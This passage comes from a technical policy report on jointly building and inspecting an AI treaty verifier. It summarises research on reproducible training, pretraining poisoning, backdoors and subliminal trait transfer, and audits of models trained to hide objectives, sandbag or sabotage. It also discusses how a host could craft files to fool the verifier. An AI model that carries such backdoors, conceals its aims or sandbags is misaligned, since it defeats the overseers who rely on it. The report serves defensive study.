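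Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. They split long sums among thousands of small processors, and different chips split them differently. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, once on an AMD chip and once on an Nvidia chip. Both runs had the same starting point and the same data in the same order. With standard software, their training loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, differed from the first step onward. The gap was typically about 1 per cent, but it reached 20 per cent at one step.

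Most training software has a deterministic mode that gives the same result each time on the same machine. According to *DASH* (2026), this mode can lower throughput by up to 37.9 per cent. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, claims in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) to have made both training and use of its model deterministic with little loss of speed. But two rival states will probably use different machines, and a deterministic mode does not make results match across them.

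The most direct solution is to make every machine add in the same order. Arun and colleagues did this with a software library, RepOps. When RepOps multiplies two tables of numbers, it can calculate many entries at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. This version worked only within a single chip and with 32-bit numbers.

Donaghy and colleagues extended RepOps to a cluster of 48 chips and found several other sources of disagreement. Some chips round once when calculating a × b + c, and others round twice. Apple's chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's normally keep them, so the library makes every chip treat them as zero. The same seed produces different random numbers on different machines, so the library calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The developers also fixed the order of the training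 files and the way the 48 chips combine their results.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) lets the order of operations vary but corrects the effects. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which usually removes the differences. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and another rounds down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the party repeating the run rounds the same way. On average, only about 20 to 25 of these recorded choices per step made a difference.

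Under a treaty, this method would leave the trainer too much freedom. With 20 two-way choices in a step, a dishonest trainer could select among 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because the data and settings stay fixed, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

Rhyner and colleagues avoid the rounding itself. They use a four-bit format in which every number is a small whole number multiplied by a power of two. Once the numbers share a common unit, each product in a sum is a whole number aₖbₖ, and the chip can hold whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴. If

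Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴,

no partial sum can go over the limit, so the chip gets the exact answer whatever order it uses. In a test on educational web pages, 99.2 per cent of the results met this condition. The software checks the condition with quick estimates and recalculates exactly when they fail. For some parts of the training, where the estimates rarely succeed, it uses the exact method from the start.

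| Work | Largest model trained | Machines | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | GPT-2, 117 million weights | Three types of Nvidia chip | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the party repeating the run |
| Arun and colleagues | Llama, 8 billion weights (fine-tuning only) | One Nvidia chip at a time | 126%, or 67% for full training of a 1-billion-weight model |
| Donaghy and colleagues | OPEN-1B, 1.61 billion weights | 48 Nvidia H100s; other chips and ordinary processors can replay single steps | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
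| Rhyner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion weights (200 steps) | AMD MI350X and Nvidia GB200 | 12–61% with larger inputs |

The extra times in the table are not directly comparable because each team measured against different software. For example, Rhyner and colleagues compared their system with ordinary four-bit training. With larger inputs, their system was still at least as fast as ordinary 16-bit training.

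OPEN-1B is the best evidence that a long training run can be reproducible. It trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps over 27.8 days. Engineering problems interrupted it several times, and after each restart the developers compared hashes for the steps they had repeated. But the same team made these comparisons on the same cluster, and nobody has reported an independent repeat of the whole run. Rhyner and colleagues also point out that Donaghy and colleagues report no replay on a different number of devices.

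The AMD and Nvidia experiment is closer to what two states would need, because every weight matched across two manufacturers' chips. But it ran for only 200 steps of 4,096 tokens each, or about 820,000 tokens, roughly an 18-millionth of a 15-trillion-token training run. Both companies are also American, and a Chinese ministry would want to see the same result on a Chinese chip, which Rhyner and colleagues did not test.

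### Finding the step where two runs part

If the final hashes differ, the states can narrow the dispute with Verde, which Arun and colleagues designed to find the first calculation on which two trainers disagree. Each trainer sends hashes of, say, 20 saved copies of the weights, spread across the run. The trainers find the first interval in which the hashes diverge, rerun it with 20 more closely spaced copies, and repeat until they reach a single step. For a run as long as OPEN-1B's, four rounds would be enough, because they can search up to 20⁴, or 160,000, steps. The reruns add less than 6 per cent to the original work.

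The trainers then compare hashes for each operation within that step. A referee with little computing power can recalculate the disputed operation, or break it into smaller pieces first. One entry in a matrix product takes a few thousand multiplications and additions, so even the 1975 processor in Princeton's warhead instrument could compute it. Nothing in the calculation is secret, so any country could check it.

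Verde always identifies the wrong result if at least one trainer is honest. It does not show whether the error came from sabotage or a faulty chip, so Cankaya's attribution problem remains. But the stakes are much lower than during an inspection, because the verifier is not yet in use and the state at fault can resume from the last step both sides agreed on.

### What retraining would cost

A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each weight and each token of training data. For a verifier with eight billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

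6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations.

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Donaghy and colleagues reached 40 per cent of that with ordinary software on eight chips. At that rate, the run would take one H100 about 500,000 hours, or 1,000 of them about three weeks. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $1 million.

Reproducible software could make the run much more expensive. OPEN-1B used only about 5 per cent of its chips' capacity. At that rate, the run would take four million chip-hours, or $8 million at the same price. With 10,000 chips, it would take only 17 days. Each state would pay for its own run, and neither the United States nor China would find this expensive for a treaty. A verifier with 70 billion weights would cost almost nine times as much, which both could still afford.

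Proving the training cryptographically instead is far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with ten million weights. Their own method trained and checked a comparable step in about six seconds.

The states should also allow for failed attempts. During development, Donaghy and colleagues saw the size of the training updates gradually increase after about 116 billion tokens. They traced this to an error in their low-precision code and had to change both the code and the design of the network. Under a treaty, a repair like this would give either side a chance to add something secretly. The safest course would be to review the change jointly, sign new hashes, draw a new seed and start again. For smaller problems, the states can agree on automatic rules beforehand. OPEN-1B had a rule that skipped five steps whenever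 an update grew too large, and it was triggered twice.

### Getting the same verdict twice

The states also need the finished verifier to behave identically on both sides' machines. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that changing the number of requests handled together, the number of chips or the chip generation shifted the accuracy of one model with seven billion weights by up to nine percentage points. Differences that large could easily change a borderline verdict from "compliant" to "not compliant".

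Inference is easier to reproduce than training. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results when the researchers fixed conditions such as the type of chip and the software versions, which are much the same conditions that Cankaya proposes a host should record. Small differences in firmware did not affect the results, but major updates to the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent. The states would therefore have to freeze the verifier's software and repeat their tests before any upgrade.

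Matching results across different chips is harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for the linear layers, which do much of a model's arithmetic.

Estimates of how much reproducibility slows a model vary widely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B gave identical output 1,000 times but lost about 61.5 per cent of its throughput, a loss that later work cut to about 34 per cent. *EigenAI* (2026) claims to keep 95 to 98 per cent of normal speed for the main calculations. A treaty verifier could tolerate even the largest of these slowdowns, because it might read only a few files a day and no customers are waiting for its output.

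### When both sides use the same corrupted tool

Matching weights could still mislead both states if both trained with the same corrupted software. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password to Unix's login program. He then made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both alterations to every new version of itself. After that, he could delete the alterations from the source code, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong.

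David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an independent compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If nobody has tampered with the suspect compiler, the final result should match it bit for bit. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways.

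In a joint build, the training software takes the compiler's place, turning data and code into weights. A corrupted Nvidia library could recognise the verifier's training program and slightly alter its calculations. If both states used that library, they would get the same bad weights, and the hashes would match.

Wheeler's answer suggests that the states should retrain with tools that have as little in common as possible. The United States could use American chips and compilers, China could use Chinese ones, and each could write its own training program from a shared mathematical specification. A library that altered the training on one side would then make the two results differ. Training software does not normally produce itself, so one independent retraining can replace Wheeler's two compilations. The exception would be a verifier trained partly on data from an existing AI model, because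 that model could pass on a fault as Thompson's compiler did.

Existing systems are not yet this independent. In the four-bit experiment, one team wrote the software for both the AMD and the Nvidia chips, and RepOps is proprietary. A state could not accept RepOps without reading its source code, and would do better to write its own version.

Two programs written separately will probably disagree at first for innocent reasons, such as different ways of calculating an exponential. The states could find most of these differences by rehearsing on a small model. Training a model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens would take a single H100 less than seven hours, even at 5 per cent of the chip's peak speed, as in OPEN-1B.

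## What agreed data and a shared starting model can still hide

Two states that follow the same flawed training recipe will still get matching hashes. A state that wants to corrupt the verifier can therefore tamper with the training data or the starting model, without touching its rival's computers.

### Too much text to read

A verifier that can process code, logs and ordinary language must be trained on a huge amount of text, most of it from the public web. A 15-trillion-token training run uses about 11 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute full-time reads about 30 million words in a working year, so reading all the text once would take one person about 375,000 working years.

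The two governments will have written very little of this text, but either could have put poisoned pages on the web years before the negotiations began. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that earlier research on poisoning focused on small sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training collection. Most of the rest comes from bulk copies of the web, which are the hardest part to vet.

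Poisoning means planting material in training data so that a model learns something its trainers did not intend. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. For the study, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents intended to make it produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

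The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size.

Spot checks would have a better chance of finding 250 documents than that percentage suggests. If the inspector's staff read a random fraction f of the collection, the chance that they come across at least one poisoned document is

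1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰.

Reading 1.2 per cent of the collection gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document. That would take 4,500 people a year, though a language model could read the whole collection if both states trusted it. Recognising a poisoned document is the harder problem. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a poisoned document can look ordinary.

Gibberish would also be of little use to a cheating host, because the filter on the verifier's output would block it and the fault would invite an investigation. Another experiment by Souly and colleagues is closer to a treaty verdict because the trigger reversed a yes-or-no decision. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (trained it further on a much smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the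 number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Anthropic cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. The study also did not test whether the planted behaviour would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1 per cent were poisoned. The backdoor survived three later stages of clean training, which taught the models to operate a computer. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model carried out the planted action at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of the test prompts, compared with 51.9 and 13.1 per cent for the smaller models. With the other kind of trigger, the largest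 model did so on only 10.5 per cent.

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying. A host needs the false verdict whenever the inspector asks, so the success rate on a single try, which is lower, would matter more. The amount of poisoned data was also large, at about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in the joint study. But the largest model still showed the behaviour some of the time when Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned data to about 500,000 tokens. The poisoning did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3.

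### Data written by one side's model

The two states will also need practice files that show what compliance and violation look like. Neither will want to release its real training logs, so they may ask an AI model to write realistic ones. The state that supplies this model could influence the verifier even if every file the model writes is accurate and harmless.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest and ask it to name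 its favourite animal. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it often becomes more likely to answer "cat". When Nief and colleagues tried this with wolves, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent under the model's default instructions. When the instructions in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT instead, the share reached 97.9 per cent.

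Cloud and colleagues suggested that the transfer happens because the two models have the same starting weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's output, whatever the output is about, then tends to move the student's weights in the same direction as the teacher's. A person who reads the numbers finds no message in them. Cloud and colleagues saw no such transfer between models that started from different weights.

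Later experiments disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports tests of whether a preference for each of three animals passed between OLMo, an American open model, and Qwen, in both directions. In four of the six cases the student named the animal less often than before, and the largest rise was 1.3 percentage points. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker than between copies of the same model. Most of their detailed tests used Pythia models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students scored higher than every control student, meaning one whose teacher had no preference. Among those 97 per cent, the median rise in preference was 35.3 points. When the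 models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent of students beat every control. Their median rise was 0.8 points, though one gained 61.1 points.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a technique that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the states should not count on full training to prevent it.

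Nief and colleagues also found that the effect mostly vanished if the student's test instructions differed from its training instructions. This is little reassurance for a treaty verifier, because the two states would probably fix its instructions in advance and use the same ones throughout.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed between models in the same way as harmless traits, such as a favourite animal. The student may also pick up a slightly different trait from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait sometimes transfers more strongly than the original one, so a test for the original can miss the related trait. For example, if a Chinese model that favoured one laboratory wrote the practice files, the verifier might end up favouring a different Chinese laboratory.

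Cleaning the files is difficult when nobody knows where the signal is. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes evidence that most of the signal sits at a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, and that hiding those positions from the student removes most of the effect. To find them, an inspector would have to guess which traits to compare. Scrambling the data does not reliably remove the signal either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers still carried 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models, but at most 36 per cent in OLMo models.

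The states can at least refuse the riskiest arrangements. If the verifier starts from Qwen, no model related to Qwen should write the verifier's practice files. The states should also accept only finished text from each other's models, not the probabilities those models assign to every possible next token. When Tang and colleagues trained student models on a teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

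### The model the build starts from

Training a verifier from scratch would take about 500,000 hours on a single H100 chip. Fine-tuning an existing model with eight billion weights on 50,000 practice files of 2,000 tokens each would take a little over three hours at the same speed. The fine-tuned model would probably also be a better verifier, because companies have already spent heavily on making the best open models capable.

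But those companies are mostly American or Chinese, and they usually publish the weights without all the training data. The two states could reproduce the last three hours of training bit for bit but could not check the much longer run before it. If Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had worked with the Chinese government to put a backdoor in the model, the United States would be fine-tuning a model with that backdoor on its own computers.

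Further training can weaken a planted behaviour without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, and the model sorted articles almost as well as one built from a clean starting model (91.55 against 91.68 per cent). A host could hardly rely on such a backdoor, but a maker who knew roughly what the later training would involve might build one that survives it more reliably. When Souly and colleagues kept training poisoned models on clean text, the attack faded slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

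A starting model can contain a backdoor that appears only after a user fine-tunes the model on harmless data, according to work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *Subliminal Corruption* (2025). Two states could test such a model for months, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor themselves when they fine-tune the model. So they would have to repeat every test on the finished verifier.

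The inspected state and the inspector could choose a starting model whose training they can repeat. Pythia's public release, for example, includes its code, its data and copies of the weights saved throughout training. But Pythia dates from 2023, and a verifier based on it would be poor at assessing training runs from 2026.

### What the defences cost

A veto works best on the practice files, because there are few enough to read. At six minutes each, three people could read 50,000 files in less than a year. Lamerton and Roger found that monitoring the training data could pick out the poisoned examples used to make their models favour a politician, even when these made up as little as 3.125 per cent of the data. Monitoring became less precise as the poisoned share fell, but it was still far more useful than questioning the finished model.

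A host could abuse the veto, though. If it planned to disguise a training run in a particular way, it could veto every practice file that showed the disguise, and the verifier would never learn to recognise it. The states could require a replacement for each vetoed file, with the same kind of violation and the same verdict. A veto should then reduce the verifier's ability only slightly.

For web text, each state could run its own filter and discard whatever either filter flagged. If a state planted 250 documents, catching 150 would leave 100, which was too few to work in the joint study. But a state that expected filters would plant more. If it planted 2,500, the filters would have to catch 96 per cent to leave 100. If each filter wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean text, the states would lose at most a tenth of their clean data. That loss seems tolerable unless it falls mainly on material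 about hacking and evasion, which the verifier needs to understand.

Filtering looks much weaker against subliminal learning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a hidden preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and removed every open reference to it from the teacher's answers. Student models from other companies still acquired the preference when trained on those answers. None of 11 data defences consistently stopped this, including a filter model that was told exactly what to look for and a second model that rewrote every answer. Most of these tests used data entirely from the biased teacher, and the effect weakened as the teacher's share of the data fell. Limiting how much of the training data either state's models may write should therefore help. Draganov and colleagues also recommend recording where data came from and auditing the model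 after training.

Old text is attractive for the same reason as the 1975 processor in Princeton's warhead instrument, since nobody writing decades ago was trying to influence a treaty verifier. Printed books held in libraries in both countries would be especially hard to tamper with. Recent online text is less safe, even from reputable sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could have altered up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. But most books old enough to be out of copyright predate computers, and a model trained only on them could not understand a training log. The states would have to add recent code and technical writing, ideally little enough to inspect closely. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much ability a verifier would lose by relying mostly on old text.

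People, rather than AI models, could write the practice files. At two hours each, 10,000 files would take ten people about a year. To produce realistic logs without a teacher model, the states could train small models, break the treaty's rules in some of the runs and keep the records. Each state could repeat the runs to confirm that the logs were genuine. These logs would be less varied, though, and a few thousand of them from small, staged violations may not prepare a verifier for a large violation that a government has tried hard to hide. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of this lost variety either.

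Training from scratch is the only one of these defences that removes the inherited weights altogether. It would cost each state only $1 million to $8 million, but it brings back the trillions of training tokens, which are too many for anyone to read. It probably also weakens the verifier more than the other defences do. The reproducible OPEN-1B has only 1.61 billion weights, and even an eight-billion-weight verifier would be far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Nobody seems to have tested how much worse it would be at judging treaty files, either.

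Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. Two states that had hashed and stored all their training data could keep searching it for years as tools improved. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that if they found poisoned documents, they might have to retrain the model from scratch, which they could afford. They would then have to decide what to do about every verdict from the old verifier, and they could check those verdicts only if the host had kept the files.

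## Who may inspect the verifier before use, and how deeply

Two states that train a verifier together from a shared recipe have little to negotiate about access, because each already holds the weights, data and code. They still have to examine each other's contributions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a rival could use joint work on verification tools to insert a backdoor and then feign compliance. Access is harder to settle when one state or a third party builds the verifier, or when a joint build starts from a company's model with undisclosed training data. The builder then has good reason to hesitate over how much to show, because a Chinese specialist who examines an American verifier for leaks, for example, will also learn which violations it misses.

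### A ladder of access

Auditors of commercial AI models already sort access into levels. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines these levels by the material an investigator holds, regardless of the investigator's role. That suits a treaty in which each state both hosts and conducts inspections.

Questions and answers are black-box access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each answer. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity and the right to fine-tune. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, code, documents and other background. For a treaty verifier, the levels might work out like this:

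| Access | What the host could find | What the inspector could find | What each could exploit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Obvious false accusations | Ordinary errors and crude bias | The host learns which disguises work; the inspector learns which requests bring accusations |
| Output probabilities | Compliant files that came close to an accusation | Violations that only just failed to pass | The host can see whether each edit brings a file closer to passing; the inspector can estimate the size and design of a host-built model |
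| Weights and internal activity | A strong reaction to the host's secret methods | Signs of a backdoor or a secret loyalty | The host can calculate deceptive files; the inspector can copy a host-built model |
| Fine-tuning | Skills a verifier should not need, such as encoding messages | An ability to spot violations that the builder suppressed | Each can adapt the other's model for its own use |
| Training data, code and logs | Practice files that teach false accusations | Poisoned files and missing kinds of violation | The host learns which disguises the verifier never saw; the inspector learns how the host trains models |
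| The developers | Undeclared orders from the inspector's government | Undeclared orders from the host's government | Each learns whom to recruit as a spy |

Most of these entries are inferences from audits of commercial models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, confirm that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Scher and Thiergart expect staff interviews to be effective for checking claims about how a model was made, and note that such interviews have strong precedent. But a government can coach its engineers beforehand, so interviews may be better at uncovering mistakes than deliberate wrongdoing.

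The host gains more than the inspector from examining the verifier closely, because the host writes the files that the verifier will read. A host with the weights can calculate how small changes to a file would shift the verdict, and so work towards a deceptive file instead of guessing. Shumailov and colleagues give this as a reason to be wary of open models, which let adversaries prepare deceptive inputs offline.

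The host also has less need to inspect the weights than the inspector does. A fixed filter and a cap on the number of verdicts limit how much the verifier can leak, whatever its weights contain, and the host can test for ordinary false accusations with files it knows to be compliant. An inspector using a verifier built by the host has no comparable protection against a false "compliant" verdict. Giving both states the same access would therefore favour the host.

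### The argument for going beyond questions

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only ask it questions. Auditors may find faults with a finite number of questions, but they cannot be sure they have found them all, and backdoors are especially hard to rule out. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

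With white-box access, an auditor can alter the network's internal activations instead of its input text and check whether a small change produces a false verdict. This may be easier than finding the trigger, because the activations represent some concepts more directly than the text does. But it can raise false alarms, because there may be no real file that could cause the change. Kezins and colleagues had the same difficulty with their safety holes.

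Casper and colleagues give the example of models that pander to a user's politics. An auditor could train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity and see whether the classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones. If it cannot, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. An inspector could check a verifier for traces of nationality in the same way. But any verifier good enough for the job would detect whether the comments in a file were in Chinese or English, so someone would have to translate and anonymise the files first.

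*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more cautious about giving auditors more than black-box access, which it treats as the necessary minimum. It examines when they need more, since black-box tests carry fewer risks and show how the system behaves in practice. But these tests won't show how a treaty verifier behaves in practice if a trigger makes it act differently in use than in testing.

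*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AI companies often give outsiders only black-box access, at the company's discretion, and that deeper access is "currently highly limited".

### What auditors have found in contests

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much these improve auditors' results. Contests in which some people hide a fault and others look for it give a rough idea of the improvement.

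In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring system and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model about its objective never revealed it under realistic conditions, but tools that read the model's internal activity could recover it. These results support deeper access, but they come from only one model.

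Sheshadri and colleagues tested far more models and got a less clear-cut result. They gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts.

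The best tool raised the agent's success rate to 58.0 per cent without showing it any weights. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped on the easiest group of models, where average success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strictly not to confess, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. The agent sometimes had good evidence and misread it. In one case, the tool found features related to programming contests, which pointed towards a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

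These results are compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because an auditor with the weights can still use every black-box method. But they show that a small model can fail to make good use of deep access. A treaty inspector also has a practical reason to ask for raw text input, since the best tool would not work through a fixed prompt. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

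*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured false accusations of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. A red team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and added odd habits such as double negatives to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, spent 160 hours of work on the models and could read their internal activity but not train them. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly.

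Fine-tuning was still the most useful of the blue team's methods. Training on one correct worked example restored every sandbagging model to full performance, though it also improved some harmless models. Examples from tasks on which the model was not sandbagging did not help. This is a problem for an inspector, who has no file containing the trigger to train on.

Auditors can miss a planted bias even when they know what to look for. When Lamerton and Roger mixed a small proportion of poisoned examples into ordinary training data, the resulting models still favoured the chosen politician in 55 to 65 per cent of conversations designed to trigger the bias. An automated auditor that had been given both the politician's name and the triggering conditions elicited the bias in only 3 of 60 conversations.

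Monitoring the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger's monitor gave its highest level of concern to 15 conversations across three samples of 100, and nine of those were poisoned. These counts are small, but a single poisoned conversation would justify an investigation. If an inspector could examine only one thing besides the verifier's answers, the training data would be a sensible choice.

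Inspectors who can read a verifier's code and logs may still miss sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher carried out ten experiments honestly and produced 12 sabotaged versions. Auditors with AI assistance spent 90 minutes on each record. They could read the code, results and logged commands, and run their own experiments. Given one sabotaged and one honest record, they would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious only 59 per cent of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. They fully identified 17 per cent of the sabotages they encountered.

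Claude Fable 5.1, a leading Anthropic model, scored 73 and 32 per cent on the same two measures without running any experiments, though its lead over the human auditors could be due to chance. At one cut-off, the human auditors flagged 51 per cent of the sabotaged records and 31 per cent of the honest ones. A state that relied on those flags to approve verifiers would reject nearly a third of the honest ones and approve about half of the sabotaged ones.

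More auditors would help, provided somebody can tell the right diagnosis from the wrong ones. With half marks for a partial diagnosis, one auditor scored 22 per cent on average, the best of two scored 34 per cent, and the best of everyone who saw the record scored 47 per cent. The records covered short research projects rather than the building of a verifier, and one researcher, who already knew the honest results, carried out all the sabotage.

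### Private examination and the right to refuse

No published treaty proposal seems to settle who should examine the verifier first, or for how long. But the verifier's weights are easier to share than an instrument for inspecting warheads. Both states can examine identical copies in private at the same time, and if the file's hash matches, it doesn't matter who held it last.

Private examination is better for finding faults, because an examiner who works in front of the builder shows the builder which methods to defeat next time. Disputes are better settled in joint sessions, where the builder can enter the same file and get the same wrong verdict. In the sandbagging contest, a referee judged whether the blue team's evidence was clear enough to support its accusations. Two states would need a similar rule, because neither will accept an unexplained reading from the other's software.

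Neither state has any reason to report a fault that works in its favour. If the inspected state finds a phrase that makes the verifier judge violations to be compliant, it will approve the verifier without mentioning the phrase. Its approval is therefore no evidence that the verifier catches violations. The inspector has to look for such faults itself, even in a verifier that it built.

According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of commercial models get from less than a week to more than 20 working days. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Governments could devote much more time to examining a verifier. A hundred specialists working for 20 days would spend 16,000 hours, 100 times as many as the blue team had in its first round. Nobody has tested whether that would be enough, and a long examination also gives a host more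 time to search for deceptive files.

A time limit works only if the host cannot keep a copy. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the developer's premises, and cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear sites. They also suggest an interface that lets the auditor run any analysis without releasing the weights. Some results could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so the developer would need a way to object to particular requests and someone to rule on the objections. Under a treaty, the examiner would also object, because whoever owns the room or the interface can record the examiner's methods.

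Each side will want a veto over the verifier, but a host with an unlimited veto could refuse every verifier. It could also include copies of its real logs in the files it uses to test the verifier. If the verifier flagged them, the host would know the verdict in advance and could refuse that verifier for an invented reason. The states could allow each side two refusals without explanation and require a repeatable fault for any further refusal. They could also keep the last approved verifier in use during a dispute, so that refusing a new one would not delay inspections.

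### Why each update reopens the question

Once both states approve a verifier, they can sign a hash that covers the weights and everything else that could change a verdict, including the prompt, the filter, the settings and the software that runs the model. In a similar check that Rowstron describes, all parties can read the auditor's source code, the chip signs a hash of the program it has loaded, and the inspector's agent confirms that this is the expected version before it asks any questions. Rival states would also want to calculate the hash on their own equipment.

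A hash shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. Slightly adjusting a billion weights might not change any verdict, while a one-line edit to the filter could let secrets out. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update to a commercial model. That is reasonable when the developer is honest about which updates are minor, but a state trying to plant a backdoor would also describe its update as minor.

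If both states can reproduce an update from the approved weights, they need to examine only the new data and code and test the updated model for accidental damage. If only one state can train the model, the other must start its examination again after each update.

Refusing all updates would also be risky. A verifier frozen in 2026 might not recognise a training method invented in 2028, and any jailbreak the host discovered would keep working. The states could schedule one update a year and let either side suspend the verifier in an emergency, but not replace it.

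### One inspection from delivery to sealing

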